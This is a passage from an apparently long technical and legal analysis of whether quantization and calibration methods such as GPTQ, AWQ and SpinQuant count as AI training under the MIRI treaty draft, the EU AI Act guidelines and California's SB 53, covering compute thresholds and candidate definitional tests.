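AWQ and SmoothQuant are harder to classify. AWQ uses its sample mainly to evaluate candidate exponents and choose one. The exponent isn't one of the model's weights, so this resembles tuning a non-learnable parameter, and the sample looks more like validation data than training data, although the chosen exponent alters the weights. SmoothQuant uses its sample to calculate scales with a formula. California's test would therefore treat the three methods alike, while the AI Act's wording separates GPTQ from the other two.

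### How the rules of treaty interpretation affect the MIRI draft

If states adopted the MIRI draft, they would interpret it under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 31 requires states to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. States consider these elements together, so a dictionary definition isn't enough. The context includes the rest of the text, including its preamble and annexes. States also take into account the parties' later agreements about the meaning of a term and their consistent practice. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one. The United States has never ratified the convention, but the International Court of Justice treats Article 31 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

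The draft's definition gives "training run" a special meaning, which weakens an argument from how engineers use the word "training". *QDA* (2026) describes post-training quantization as working on a trained model "without retraining it", and *GPTQ-intrinsic LoRA* (2026) refers to "training-free compression". But the draft replaces the word "training" with a longer test, and the terms of that test, such as "optimizes", "search" and "learning", keep their ordinary meanings. Specialists who call GPTQ training-free also say that it minimizes an error over data. On the ordinary meaning of those terms alone, AWQ and GPTQ probably meet the definition.

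The context supports a narrower reading. Every example in the list gives a model new abilities or behavior, or searches for better parameters on a large scale, and none makes a smaller copy of a model. Lawyers often read general words in light of the examples that accompany them, which would limit "other search/learning methods" to methods of the same kind as those listed. This approach has less force here than it sometimes does, because "including" normally introduces an incomplete list and the general words come before the examples instead of following them as a catch-all.

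In the draft's definition of pre-training, the purpose of optimizing the parameters is "to learn generalizable patterns or representations". If "optimizes" has the same sense in the definition of a training run, calibration falls outside that definition, since GPTQ isn't meant to teach the model any patterns. But a party that favored the broad reading could use the same passage to argue that Scher and colleagues knew how to require this kind of learning and chose to do so only for pre-training.

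The object and purpose also favor the narrower reading, at least for calibration on generic text. Under Article I, the parties would not develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) or allow activities that "materially advance toward ASI". Calibration normally makes a model slightly worse. It also lets people run existing models on fewer chips, which fits another aim of the draft. Scher and colleagues mention "preserving access to current, safe AI applications" in the abstract of the version published in July 2026.

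A party that wanted a broad reading could also appeal to the agreement's purpose. According to the notes to the draft, a ban limited to today's machine learning might push researchers towards new methods that escape its definitions. If anything called "calibration" fell outside the agreement, a developer would have a reason to give that name to something more ambitious. Because the agreement is meant to prevent even an accidental superintelligence, its interpreters should arguably resolve doubts in favor of caution.

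The narrower reading is probably better for ordinary calibration, but it relies on context and purpose to exclude AWQ and GPTQ, which the words alone cover. Two governments could disagree about it in good faith. To settle such disagreements, the draft lets its Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would carry out the agreement, propose a clearer technical definition, which either the United States or China could veto.

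### Defining broadly and exempting expressly

The obvious objection to the learning view is that it is too broad. If GPTQ is training, then a hobbyist who uses it to shrink an open model to fit her own computer is training that model, and an inspector might have to treat thousands of harmless conversions as regulated activity. Defenders of the learning view can answer that an agreement need not prohibit everything it defines as training. It can define training broadly and expressly exempt calibration from the prohibition.

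The Chemical Weapons Convention works in a similar way. Many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so a fixed list of banned substances would either disrupt industry or leave gaps. The convention treats toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons unless they are meant for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with it. A water company can keep chlorine, but the exemption wouldn't cover a stock far larger than it needed for treating water.

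Under a broad definition with an exemption, the developer would have to show that a procedure meets the exemption's conditions, whereas under a narrow definition an inspector would first have to show that something called quantization was really training. The MIRI draft already has some of the necessary provisions, since its technical body could authorize exceptions and the smallest training runs would need no approval. An express exemption would still be clearer, because a developer could rely on it without asking how a court might interpret "optimizes".

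The exemption is then hard to write. It can't cover every procedure that copies the original model, because that would exempt distillation too. It also can't rely only on the developer's aim of making the model smaller, because EfficientQAT can shrink a model and teach it new skills in the same run. The chemical convention deals with a comparable problem by checking quantities as well as purposes. An exemption for calibration would need a similar measurable condition, such as a limit on how much computation it uses or how much it changes the model's capabilities.

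## The case for deciding by compute or by change in capability

On the third view, a limit on computation or on change in capability can replace the definition of training, not just narrow an exemption for calibration. If a procedure uses very little computation and gives the model no new ability, an agreement can leave it unregulated without settling whether it is compression or learning. The European Union already treats modified models in roughly this way, and MIRI's draft would do the same for small training runs.

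### The European Commission's rule for modified models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list quantization, distillation and merging weights as ways a provider may produce new versions of a model. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market. Because these new versions make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, the Commission defines "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes any later development by the provider, even after release.

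The Commission therefore treats a company's model and a 4-bit copy the company makes with GPTQ as one model. The company must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model is among the most powerful, continue to assess its risks. The same would be true if the company had used quantization-aware training. One question Miotti's draft leaves open is whether a developer's quantized copy needs its own clearance. It would not need one under a treaty that copied the Commission's approach.

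The Commission applies a different test when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of a legal threshold instead. That cutoff is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models with "systemic risk", the class that carries extra duties, and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

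Calibration would almost never reach a third of the compute used in the original training. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, while a forward pass takes two, so a company that ran only forward passes would have to calibrate on as much text as the original developer trained on. Quantization-aware training also has a backward pass, so the company would need only a third of that text.

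The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of May 2026, the official page showed no revision of the guidelines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the one-third test and adds that companies that modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The Commission's AI Office has also answered questions about models modified by another company. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that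 the office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

### Two ways to count training compute

The Commission measures training compute in two ways, and calibration fits one better than the other. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, it counts the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For models with systemic risk, and to decide which models belong in that class, it counts cumulative compute. According to Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, this includes compute for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment".

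GPTQ updates parameters, so at least some of its compute counts under the first of these measures. How much counts depends on how "directly" is interpreted. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and the usual sample of about 262,000 tokens, the forward pass takes about 8.8 trillion operations, and computing XXᵀ takes about the same number. Rounding the weights and compensating for the errors takes about 0.07 trillion. A strict reading counts only that last step, which is less than 1% of the total. The broader reading is more natural, because the Commission's formula for ordinary training includes the forward pass even though only the final step of each cycle changes a weight.

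AWQ raises a different problem, which is whether discarded trials count. It tries 20 exponents for each layer and discards 19. Under the Commission's rule for a similar case, if a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By analogy, the compute for all 20 of AWQ's trials would count.

On the recital alone, calibration would add nothing to cumulative compute, because nobody who uses GPTQ in the normal way intends to enhance a model's capabilities. But the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities and, "in particular", any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The Commission would therefore probably count GPTQ under both measures, though a court that started from the recital could disagree.

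The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and providers report their totals to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPTQ uses far too little compute to change either digit, so whether it is counted makes very little difference to the reported total.

How a rule counts the original model's compute matters much more. When a developer builds a model from existing weights, the Commission adds the compute that went into those weights to the new model's total. A quantized copy starts from the original's weights, so its total should include all of the original's compute. But the total for a distilled model that starts from random weights need not include the compute used to train its teacher. If a treaty adopted both rules, a 4-bit copy of a restricted model would stay restricted, but a new model trained to imitate it might not be restricted.

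California uses cumulative compute too. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The law doesn't define "material". Calibration modifies the weights, but a lawyer could argue that a change is material only if it affects what the model can do. Counting integer operations closes a possible gap, because quantized models often use integer arithmetic, which a count of only floating-point operations would miss.

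### What calibration and quantization-aware training cost

Scher and colleagues propose two main thresholds in the MIRI draft. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Runs below 10²² would need neither. Post-training would have a lower ceiling of 10²³.

The table's estimates use the same two and six FLOP per weight per token. For the two runs with a published running time, the upper bound assumes that an A100 chip ran throughout at 300 trillion operations per second, the peak speed the Commission uses in its own examples.

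| Procedure | Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Compared with 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ on OPT-175B, one forward pass over the sample | 2 × 175 billion weights × 262,144 tokens | 9.2 × 10¹⁶ | About 110,000 times smaller |
| GPTQ on OPT-175B, whole run | 4.2 hours on one A100 | At most 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | At least 2,200 times smaller |
| EfficientQAT on Llama-2-70B | 41 hours on one A100 | At most 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | At least 230 times smaller |
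| NVIDIA's distillation of a 49-billion-weight model | 6 × 49 billion weights × 0.3 billion tokens | 8.8 × 10¹⁹ | About 110 times smaller |
| Quantization-aware training of 70 billion weights on 10 billion tokens | 6 × 70 billion × 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 2.4 times smaller |
| The same model on 30 billion tokens | 6 × 70 billion × 30 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.3 times larger |

A single A100 would need more than a year at full speed to reach 10²² FLOP, whereas GPTQ took about four hours. GPTQ probably used much less compute than the upper bound, because no chip runs at full speed all the time. A second pass through each quantized block and the computation of XXᵀ would bring the total to a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP. To reach 10²² FLOP with forward passes alone, a developer would have to run OPT-175B on about 29 billion tokens, roughly 110,000 times the usual sample.

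Quantization-aware training of a model with 70 billion weights would reach the threshold at about 24 billion tokens. Distillation would reach it sooner, at about 18 billion, if the teacher's forward passes also count. The last two rows use the amounts of text after which accuracy stopped improving in the ParetoQ experiments at 4 bits and at 2 bits. Liu and colleagues ran those experiments on smaller models, so a 70-billion-weight model might need a different amount. If it needed the same, only the 2-bit version would require approval, which happens to match their distinction between repairing a model and partly rebuilding it.

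A fixed threshold restricts small models less than large ones. A developer could train a model with 7 billion weights on about 240 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model. But a relative threshold allows more computation on the largest models, where restrictions matter most for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence.

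The margin below the threshold could also shrink. Scher and colleagues expect developers to get more capable models from the same amount of compute as algorithms and data improve, and the parties to the agreement could change the thresholds. But if they halved the 10²² threshold every year, it would still take about eleven years to reach the upper bound on the compute for GPTQ on OPT-175B.

### What the total includes

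The size of the threshold matters less than what the coalition counts towards it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, both above the proposed ban's threshold. The ban applies to new training, so people could go on using these models. But if calibration counted as training and the coalition added the compute it used to the original total, anyone who ran GPTQ on DeepSeek-R1 would be conducting a prohibited run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the coalition counted only the new compute, the same person would need no permission.

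The separate limit on post-training suggests that only new compute should count. A ceiling of 10²³ would make little sense if it included pre-training compute, because any model that had already used more than that could receive no post-training at all. The agreement should still specify that only new compute counts, because the two ways of counting give opposite results for the same four-hour job.

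Counting only new compute creates a loophole for training but not for calibration. A developer could split 30 billion tokens of quantization-aware training into three runs of 10 billion, each below 10²², unless the coalition added successive runs together. Splitting calibration wouldn't help, because once GPTQ has put every weight on the grid, a second run with the same grid has no rounding error to compensate for and changes no weights.

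The boundary between pre-training and post-training also affects quantization-aware training. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. This would exceed the post-training ceiling if it were a separate stage after pre-training, but would need only approval if it were the last part of a pre-training run below 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would therefore give developers a reason to make the quantized phase part of pre-training. The coalition would then at least see the whole run, and the compute would count whatever the developer called each phase.

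The draft lets the coalition's technical body authorize exceptions, so that body could instead allow ordinary calibration by keeping a list of approved techniques. The list would include GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant, with a maximum sample size for each. A developer using a listed method would not have to calculate FLOP. However, developers would have to wait for the body to approve new methods, and researchers often publish variants of GPTQ.

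### Change in capability as the test

The Commission describes training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and the one-third figure only indicates when a modification is likely to have changed the model significantly. A treaty could instead measure the change directly by testing the model before and after the modification.

A compute rule and a capability rule would treat some quantization runs differently. Chen and colleagues used EfficientQAT to quantize LLaMA-7B and train it on instructions, which gave the model a clear gain on a broad test of knowledge. With the 25 million tokens that their method normally uses, such a run takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than the upper bound for GPTQ on OPT-175B and about one ten-thousandth of MIRI's threshold. A compute rule would not cover this run, but a capability rule could. The reverse would be true of quantization-aware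 training that used 30 billion tokens only to recover what a 70-billion-weight model had lost at 2 bits. That run would need approval under the compute rule but not under the capability rule.

On the evidence from OPT-175B, calibration does not count as training under either a compute rule or a capability rule. But the 4-bit copy scored slightly higher on LAMBADA, so a capability rule needs a margin for chance. It also needs to specify which benchmarks to use, because a model such as MobileLLM-1.5B can improve on reasoning questions after 4-bit training while its perplexity gets worse.

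The direction of the change also matters. Round-to-nearest quantization at 3 bits ruins OPT-175B, which is plainly a "significant change" in its capabilities, but preventing superintelligence doesn't require restricting it. A treaty would do better to refer to an increase in capability, measured against the 16-bit original rather than a rounded copy.

A capability rule is also harder to apply in advance. A developer can estimate FLOP from the number of weights and tokens before starting, which matters because the MIRI draft depends on approval before larger runs begin. Nobody can measure a gain in capability until the new model exists, and the tests might miss an ability no one thought to look for. These problems favor using compute as the first filter and adding capability tests for procedures that use little compute but could still add something new. Instruction training that includes quantization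 would need those tests, but calibration on ordinary text hardly would.

### Rules that have no threshold

A compute threshold doesn't help if the rule forbids every change to the weights, however small. For example, if regulators in the "hardwired pause" approved only one exact set of weights for the chips, a 4-bit version would be forbidden even if producing it took very few operations.

Under such a rule, though, it wouldn't matter whether calibration is learning, since even round-to-nearest changes the weights. The regulator would have to approve the quantized version or state which changes it allows.

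The distinction between compression and learning would matter under a rule that forbade training of any size but allowed other changes to a model. A state might impose such a rule on a data center permitted only to run existing models. Round-to-nearest would be legal there, and GPTQ would be legal only if it weren't training. Defenders of the third view can recommend a small allowance, perhaps 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model, enough for GPTQ on OPT-175B. But that allowance would also cover a short fine-tuning run on a small model, so a regulator who wanted no training at all would still need a definition of training.

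### More capable models on the same chips

Quantization can also weaken an agreement without teaching a model anything, by letting the model run on less hardware. Sixteen H100 chips have a total of 1,280 GB of memory, enough for at most 640 billion weights at 16 bits or about 2.5 trillion at 4 bits. A limit on training compute doesn't account for this difference, because no one has trained a larger model.

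This is a serious objection for an agreement that relies on controlling chips. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development needs thousands of them. Quantization doesn't undermine that argument for training, but it makes it easier to run a powerful model on a few chips that inspectors have not found. Round-to-nearest has the same effect wherever it works well enough, so classifying calibration as learning wouldn't solve the problem. Limits on who may hold the weights, or on the use of chips for inference, would address it more directly.

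The MIRI proposal also limits research, and those limits probably cover quantization. Article VIII of the treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It restricts improvements to the methods "used to create frontier models" if they would increase capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". A better quantization method makes a model more efficient to deploy and use. The treaty's exclusion for methods such as prompting doesn't apply to quantization, so the article covers it if preparing a finished model for release is part of creating it.

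The article restricts improvements, so running GPTQ in its existing form would not be restricted research, but inventing a faster or more accurate successor probably would be. The wording seems to cover advances like GPTQ itself, which was a much faster version of an earlier method. The agency's research division would classify such work as either controlled, meaning the state must monitor it, or banned, meaning no state could fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist it.

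Two other categories could apply. The first covers training methods optimized for "widely available or consumer hardware", which would include a new form of calibration for home computers if calibration counts as training. Whether it does makes little difference here, because the efficiency clause would probably cover the method anyway. The second covers the design of more efficient AI chips, such as chips built for 4-bit arithmetic.

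Scher and colleagues describe their research restrictions as narrowly targeted at work that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement hard to verify. Article VIII begins with a similar statement of purpose, so researchers can argue that routine quantization work should be left alone. But the efficiency clause is broader than that purpose. Its wording would cover a method that only lowered a hospital's electricity bill, as well as one that let a frontier model run on a few hidden chips, though only the second falls within the stated purpose. The research division could clarify the boundary if asked, and the case for restriction would depend on how much hardware the new method saved, not on whether it used calibration data.

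## Does the absence of a backward pass mark a real boundary?

Gradient descent and GPTQ's formula move the second weight of the earlier pair to the same value, 0.24, so the solution method doesn't settle whether the result is compression or learning. Many methods that researchers present as post-training quantization use gradients. This counts against a reply that defenders of the compression view could make, that real training methods use a backward pass and real calibration methods don't. The gradient-based quantization methods differ in which error the gradient comes from and in what the gradient can change.

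### Gradient descent without a backward pass

Liu, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2025), in *AWP*, quantize a layer by projected gradient descent. Each iteration takes a step that lowers the layer error and then rounds every weight to the grid. If W is the original layer, Q its current version and C the matrix XXᵀ divided by the number of tokens, the gradient is

2(Q − W)C

AWP uses gradients but has no backward pass. It can calculate the gradients from the weights and the same input correlations that GPTQ uses, so it doesn't need to carry an error back through the model or even run the layer again.

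AWP starts from round-to-nearest and runs for ten iterations. On Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits, it gave a perplexity of 6.55, against 6.64 for AWQ and 9.95 for GPTQ. GPTQ's score is unusually poor for 4 bits with small groups, so the narrow lead over AWQ is probably the better measure of AWP's advantage. At 2 bits all three methods failed. AWP would also fail on the pair of weights with a correlation of 0.9. With its standard step size, it would keep moving from (1, 1) to (0, 0) and back, and after ten iterations end at the round-to-nearest answer.

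### Learning which way to round

AdaRound decides whether to round each weight up or down. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, began with the model's final loss, not the layer error. If quantization changes the weights by δ, the loss changes by about

gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of the final loss and H its Hessian. They dropped the first term because g is close to zero in a fully trained network. They also ignored interactions between layers, and assumed that each output of a layer affects the loss separately and equally strongly for every input. What remains is the layer error.

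Ordinary training follows the first term because it contains the direction that would improve the model's predictions. The second term only measures how much harm a change does. AdaRound uses gradient descent, but Nagel and colleagues had already removed the first term from the error it minimizes.

AdaRound gives each weight a number between 0 (round down) and 1 (round up). Gradient descent adjusts these numbers, and a penalty gradually pushes each one to 0 or 1. On ResNet-18, a small image classifier, Nagel and colleagues used 1,024 unlabeled images. At 4 bits, round-to-nearest cut accuracy from 69.7% to 24.0%, and AdaRound brought it back to 68.6%.

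*Up or Down? Adaptive Rounding for Post-Training Quantization* also minimized the basic layer error without gradients, by repeatedly sampling possible roundings and favoring the better ones. This took several hours and gave 65.8% accuracy, while gradient descent took a few minutes and gave 66.6%. A rule that treated only the gradient version as training would classify the two procedures differently even though they have the same objective and nearly the same result.

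### From one layer to a block

BRECQ applies the same idea to a block of several layers, so that the rounding in one layer can offset errors from another. *Pack-PTQ* (2025) credits this with reducing overfitting. *Post-Training Quantization for Cross-Platform Learned Image Compression* (2022) used BRECQ on neural networks that compress pictures, with 20,000 gradient steps per block. In one network, quantization without tuning made the compressed pictures 1.33% larger. AdaRound reduced the increase to 0.74% and BRECQ to 0.66%, but on another network the two methods tied. The study left out BRECQ's usual weighting of errors by their estimated effect on the final loss. Researchers still use block reconstruction. *VisionMX* (2026), for example, uses it to adjust rounding variables and the constants added to each layer's output.

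*OmniQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) leaves the original weights unchanged and learns settings for the quantizer. These settings determine how far to clip the largest weights and, where it helps, how to scale and shift the activations. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and one step size per row, clipping has 8,192 learned values, compared with 16.8 million weights. The loss is the difference between the outputs of the original block and the quantized one. The method makes 20 passes over 128 segments of text, or 2,560 updates per block.

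The gain was large at 2 bits. With a step size for every 128 weights, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 9.72 with OmniQuant and 44.01 with GPTQ, compared with 5.68 for the original model. At 4 bits the gap was only 0.08. Shao and colleagues used WikiText-2 for both calibration and the perplexity tests, which may have improved these scores. But OmniQuant also did well on reasoning tests. With 4-bit weights and activations, it scored 52.7%, compared with 46.4% for LLM-QAT combined with SmoothQuant, even though LLM-QAT trains all the weights.

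AutoRound, which vLLM's guide recommends alongside GPTQ and AWQ, adjusts both rounding and clipping. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Weight Rounding via Signed Gradient Descent for the Quantization of LLMs*, add a number v to each weight before rounding it and update that number by

v ← v − η × sign(gradient)

The step size η starts at 0.005 and falls linearly to zero over 200 steps, so v can move by at most 0.5 in total. On a fixed grid, this is just enough to change whether a weight rounds up or down. GPTQ's compensation has no such limit and can move a weight past both of its neighboring grid values. In this respect, the gradient-based method has less freedom than GPTQ, which uses no gradients.

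Cheng and colleagues calibrated AutoRound on 512 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, about a million tokens in total. At 2 bits, Mistral-7B averaged 52.7% on 11 tests with AutoRound and 39.6% with GPTQ, compared with 63.3% for the unquantized model. At 4 bits with small groups, AutoRound and GPTQ differed by 0.3 points, and round-to-nearest did as well as GPTQ.

Cheng and colleagues describe their method as combining the strengths of quantization-aware training and post-training quantization. Their procedure closely resembles the block-by-block stage of EfficientQAT. EfficientQAT adjusts the weights themselves and uses eight times as many passages, but for a treaty the main difference would be that only one of the methods has "training" in its name. The terms overlap even more in *BiSup* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a post-training method that uses "quantization-aware parameter-efficient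 fine-tuning". It learns small matrices that modify the weights, but its target is still the output of the original layers.

### Using the final loss to decide which errors matter

GPTQ counts an error in a layer's output equally on every token, although some errors affect the model's predictions much more than others. *GuidedQuant* (2025) addresses this by running a backward pass through the whole model before quantization starts. As Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *G2PTQ*, it then replaces GPTQ's Hessian for output j with

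H_j = (1/n) Σ g_jt² x_t x_tᵀ

The sum runs over n tokens. The vector x_t holds the layer's inputs at token t, and g_jt is the rate at which the final loss would change if output j changed at that token. If every g_jt were the same, the result would be GPTQ's matrix, apart from a constant factor. To save memory, GuidedQuant averages these matrices over groups of outputs.

Weighting tokens by the loss's sensitivity can change a stored weight. Suppose the two inputs of the earlier pair are equal on half the tokens and opposite on the other half. Their correlation is zero, so GPTQ rounds (0.6, 0.6) to (1, 1). If the final loss is three times as sensitive to the output on the tokens where the inputs are equal, those tokens count nine times as much. The weighted correlation is then (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, and GPTQ rounds the same pair of weights to (1, 0).

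When the final loss is the next-token loss, these sensitivities depend on the correct next tokens, so outside targets affect the stored weights. But squaring g_jt removes its sign, leaving a measure of how much an error on a token matters without the direction that would improve the prediction. The original weights still have an error of zero, so no other weights can score better on GuidedQuant's own measure.

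G2PTQ, published in September 2026, uses the gradient that GPTQ leaves out. It reduces the difference between the outputs of the original and quantized versions of each block, except for the last block, where it reduces the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. Before quantizing each block, it runs backward passes through that block alone to compute a new gradient and Hessian. Each weight update is GPTQ's compensation plus a correction in the direction the gradient indicates. The size of the correction is limited because, without a limit, the updates grew until the model was useless.

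Unlike the gradient in ordinary training, this one is zero at the start, because the original model reproduces itself perfectly. It becomes useful only after rounding earlier weights has introduced errors to correct. If the grid could represent every original weight exactly, the gradient would stay at zero and G2PTQ would change nothing.

On LLaMA-3 8B at 2 bits, the more thorough version of G2PTQ averaged 51.2% on seven tests, compared with 43.2% for GuidedQuant, 38.6% for GPTQ and 69.8% for the unquantized model. At 4 bits, all three methods were within about 1.3 points of the unquantized model. In a separate test on a small model at 3 bits, replacing GPTQ's layer error with the block error raised accuracy from 33.1% to 37.4%. Refreshing the Hessian, adding the gradient and using KL divergence for the last block together added another 2.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from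 a better measure of the quantized model's errors rather than from following a gradient. For a model with 8 billion weights, G2PTQ took 2.2 hours on one chip and GPTQ took 26 minutes.

### Learning a rotation from next-token targets

*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to ordinary training. It rotates the activations to spread out the outliers that make them hard to round. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns activations of 4 and 0 in two channels into about 2.8 in each. The reverse rotation in the weights cancels the change, so the unquantized model gives the same output.

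When Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried 100 random rotations on LLaMA-2 7B, the best scored 13 points higher than the worst, so they learned the rotations instead. Their software runs 800 passages from WikiText-2 through the model with rounded activations, computes the next-token loss and carries the gradient back through all the layers. It updates the rotations 100 times while the weights stay frozen. GPTQ then rounds the rotated weights. The rotations contain about 0.26% as many numbers as the model has weights, which is roughly 17 million for a 7-billion-weight model.

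With weights, activations and the cache all at 4 bits, LLaMA-2 7B scored 64.0% on eight tests, compared with 44.9% for LLM-QAT and 66.9% for the original model. Much of the benefit comes from rotation itself, even when the rotations aren't learned. On LLaMA-3 8B, random rotations of a well-chosen type scored 63.9% and learned ones 65.5%. The paper reports that learning the rotations added 16 points on Mistral-7B, but the random-rotation scores for that model are identical to those of a different configuration in the same table, so they may be a copying error.

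SpinQuant runs a backward pass through the whole model and uses an optimizer and outside next-token targets. But no rotation it could learn would change what the unquantized model computes, so those targets can affect only which rounding errors the quantized copy has.

### Four possible tests

A drafter who wanted a simple rule could ask whether a procedure uses data, uses a gradient, runs a backward pass through the whole model, or has a loss with outside targets. The table applies each of these tests to the methods, including quantization-aware training (QAT). "PTQ" stands for post-training quantization.

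| Method | Usual name | Any data | Any gradient | Backward pass through the whole model | Outside targets in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | PTQ | No | No | No | No |
| SmoothQuant, AWQ, GPTQ | PTQ | Yes | No | No | No |
| AWP | PTQ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AdaRound | PTQ | Yes | Yes | No, one layer | No |
| OmniQuant, AutoRound, BiSup | PTQ | Yes | Yes | No, one block | No |
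| BRECQ without final-loss weighting | PTQ | Yes | Yes | No, one block | No |
| G2PTQ | PTQ | Yes | Yes | No, one block | No |
| GuidedQuant | PTQ | Yes | Yes | Yes | With the next-token loss, but only to weight errors |
| SpinQuant | PTQ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EfficientQAT | QAT | Yes | Yes | In the second stage | In the second stage |
| LLM-QAT, NVIDIA's distillation | QAT | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
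| ParetoQ | QAT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the tests reproduces the usual division. A test based on data use classifies every post-training method except round-to-nearest as training. A test based on gradients does the same for every post-training method that uses data, except GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant. A test based on a backward pass through the whole model reclassifies GuidedQuant and SpinQuant as training, and EfficientQAT's first stage as not training. The outside-targets test also counts SpinQuant, and arguably GuidedQuant, as training, but it excludes LLM-QAT and NVIDIA's distillation.

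The choice would matter most under a rule with no compute threshold. OmniQuant's longest run on a Llama-2 model took 16 hours on one A100, or at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is less than 1/500 of the compute at which MIRI's draft would require approval. The draft's definition of a training run also covers search, so a developer couldn't avoid it just by not using gradients.

### What each line gets wrong

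The data test is the simplest, and it resembles SB 1047's phrase about exposing a model to additional data. But it treats SmoothQuant's measurement of the largest activations like a full training run. It could also miss LLM-QAT, which trains every weight on text the model itself generated and is described as "data-free" in its paper's full title. A rule about data would have to specify that generated text counts.

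A rule about gradients or backward passes has one advantage, since it describes a step in the computation rather than a purpose. But learning requires neither. A developer can add a new final layer to a model and fit it to labeled examples with the least-squares formula. This gives the model a new classifier without computing a gradient. Random search can also use outside targets, such as labels. Nagel and colleagues tried 100 random roundings of ResNet-18's first layer and measured each one's accuracy on labeled images. The best scored 63.1%, against 52.3% for round-to-nearest. They did this to show that better roundings exist, but a developer who kept the best one would be choosing weights by their accuracy on labeled data.

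Random search is much less efficient than gradient descent for a model with billions of weights, so the backward pass remains a good sign of large-scale training today. But using it as a legal boundary would give developers a reason to look for substitutes, and would wrongly include GuidedQuant, which runs a backward pass only to identify which quantization errors matter.

Counting the values a method sets seems more promising but has two problems. It would clearly separate AWQ from ordinary training, since AWQ sets one exponent per layer and can hardly teach a model much that way. However, GPTQ chooses a grid value for every weight, so it would fall on the same side as ParetoQ. The count also understates the effect of changing a few influential numbers. EfficientQAT's second stage trains only the step sizes, which number less than 1% of the weights when the group size is 128. When Chen and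 colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on instructions, a 1% limit would have exempted this stage, although the gain in knowledge scores presumably came from it, because the first stage only copies the original blocks.

The most defensible boundary is based on the objective, but "outside targets" defines it too loosely. The term wrongly includes SpinQuant, whose targets can't alter the unquantized model. Unless the drafter counts another model's outputs as outside targets, it also wrongly excludes distillation from a stronger teacher, which can pass on abilities the original model lacks.

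A better test would be whether the procedure would leave the model's behavior unchanged if the grid were fine enough. The case for compression began with this contrast between GPTQ and next-token training, and it also holds for methods that use gradients. AWP, AdaRound, OmniQuant, AutoRound and G2PTQ pass because the original model already has zero error. SpinQuant passes because its rotations cancel. ParetoQ and the second stage of EfficientQAT fail because the next-token loss would still change the model without any rounding. A method that added a small next-token term to a copying loss would fail for the same reason.

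This test also has weaknesses. It exempts distilling a model into a quantized copy of itself, even over billions of tokens, so an agreement meant to control large runs would still need a compute limit. Its result depends on the actual objective rather than the declared one, as LLM-QAT's apparent learning from WikiText-2 suggests. And a copying objective can produce a copy that does better than the original on some measures. A 4-bit version of the 125-billion-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, made with G2PTQ, had a lower perplexity than the original (4.55 against 4.70), though its accuracy on seven tests was 0.3 points lower.

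## How much of the calibration data ends up in the model?

A quantized copy can beat the original model on one score without having learned anything from its calibration text. To measure the text's effect, researchers change only the text and keep the model, the quantization grid and the method fixed. Well-chosen text may reduce the damage that quantization does on similar text, but the copy may also overfit to the calibration text and do worse on other domains. In both cases, the copy can still be worse than the original at everything. Only a score above the original's, by more than the noise in the test, would suggest that the copy had gained an ability.

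### Early experiments, from OPT to Llama 3

Lin and colleagues ran an early test on OPT-6.7B at 3 bits. They calibrated on either medical abstracts from PubMed or emails from the energy company Enron, then measured perplexity on other samples of both.

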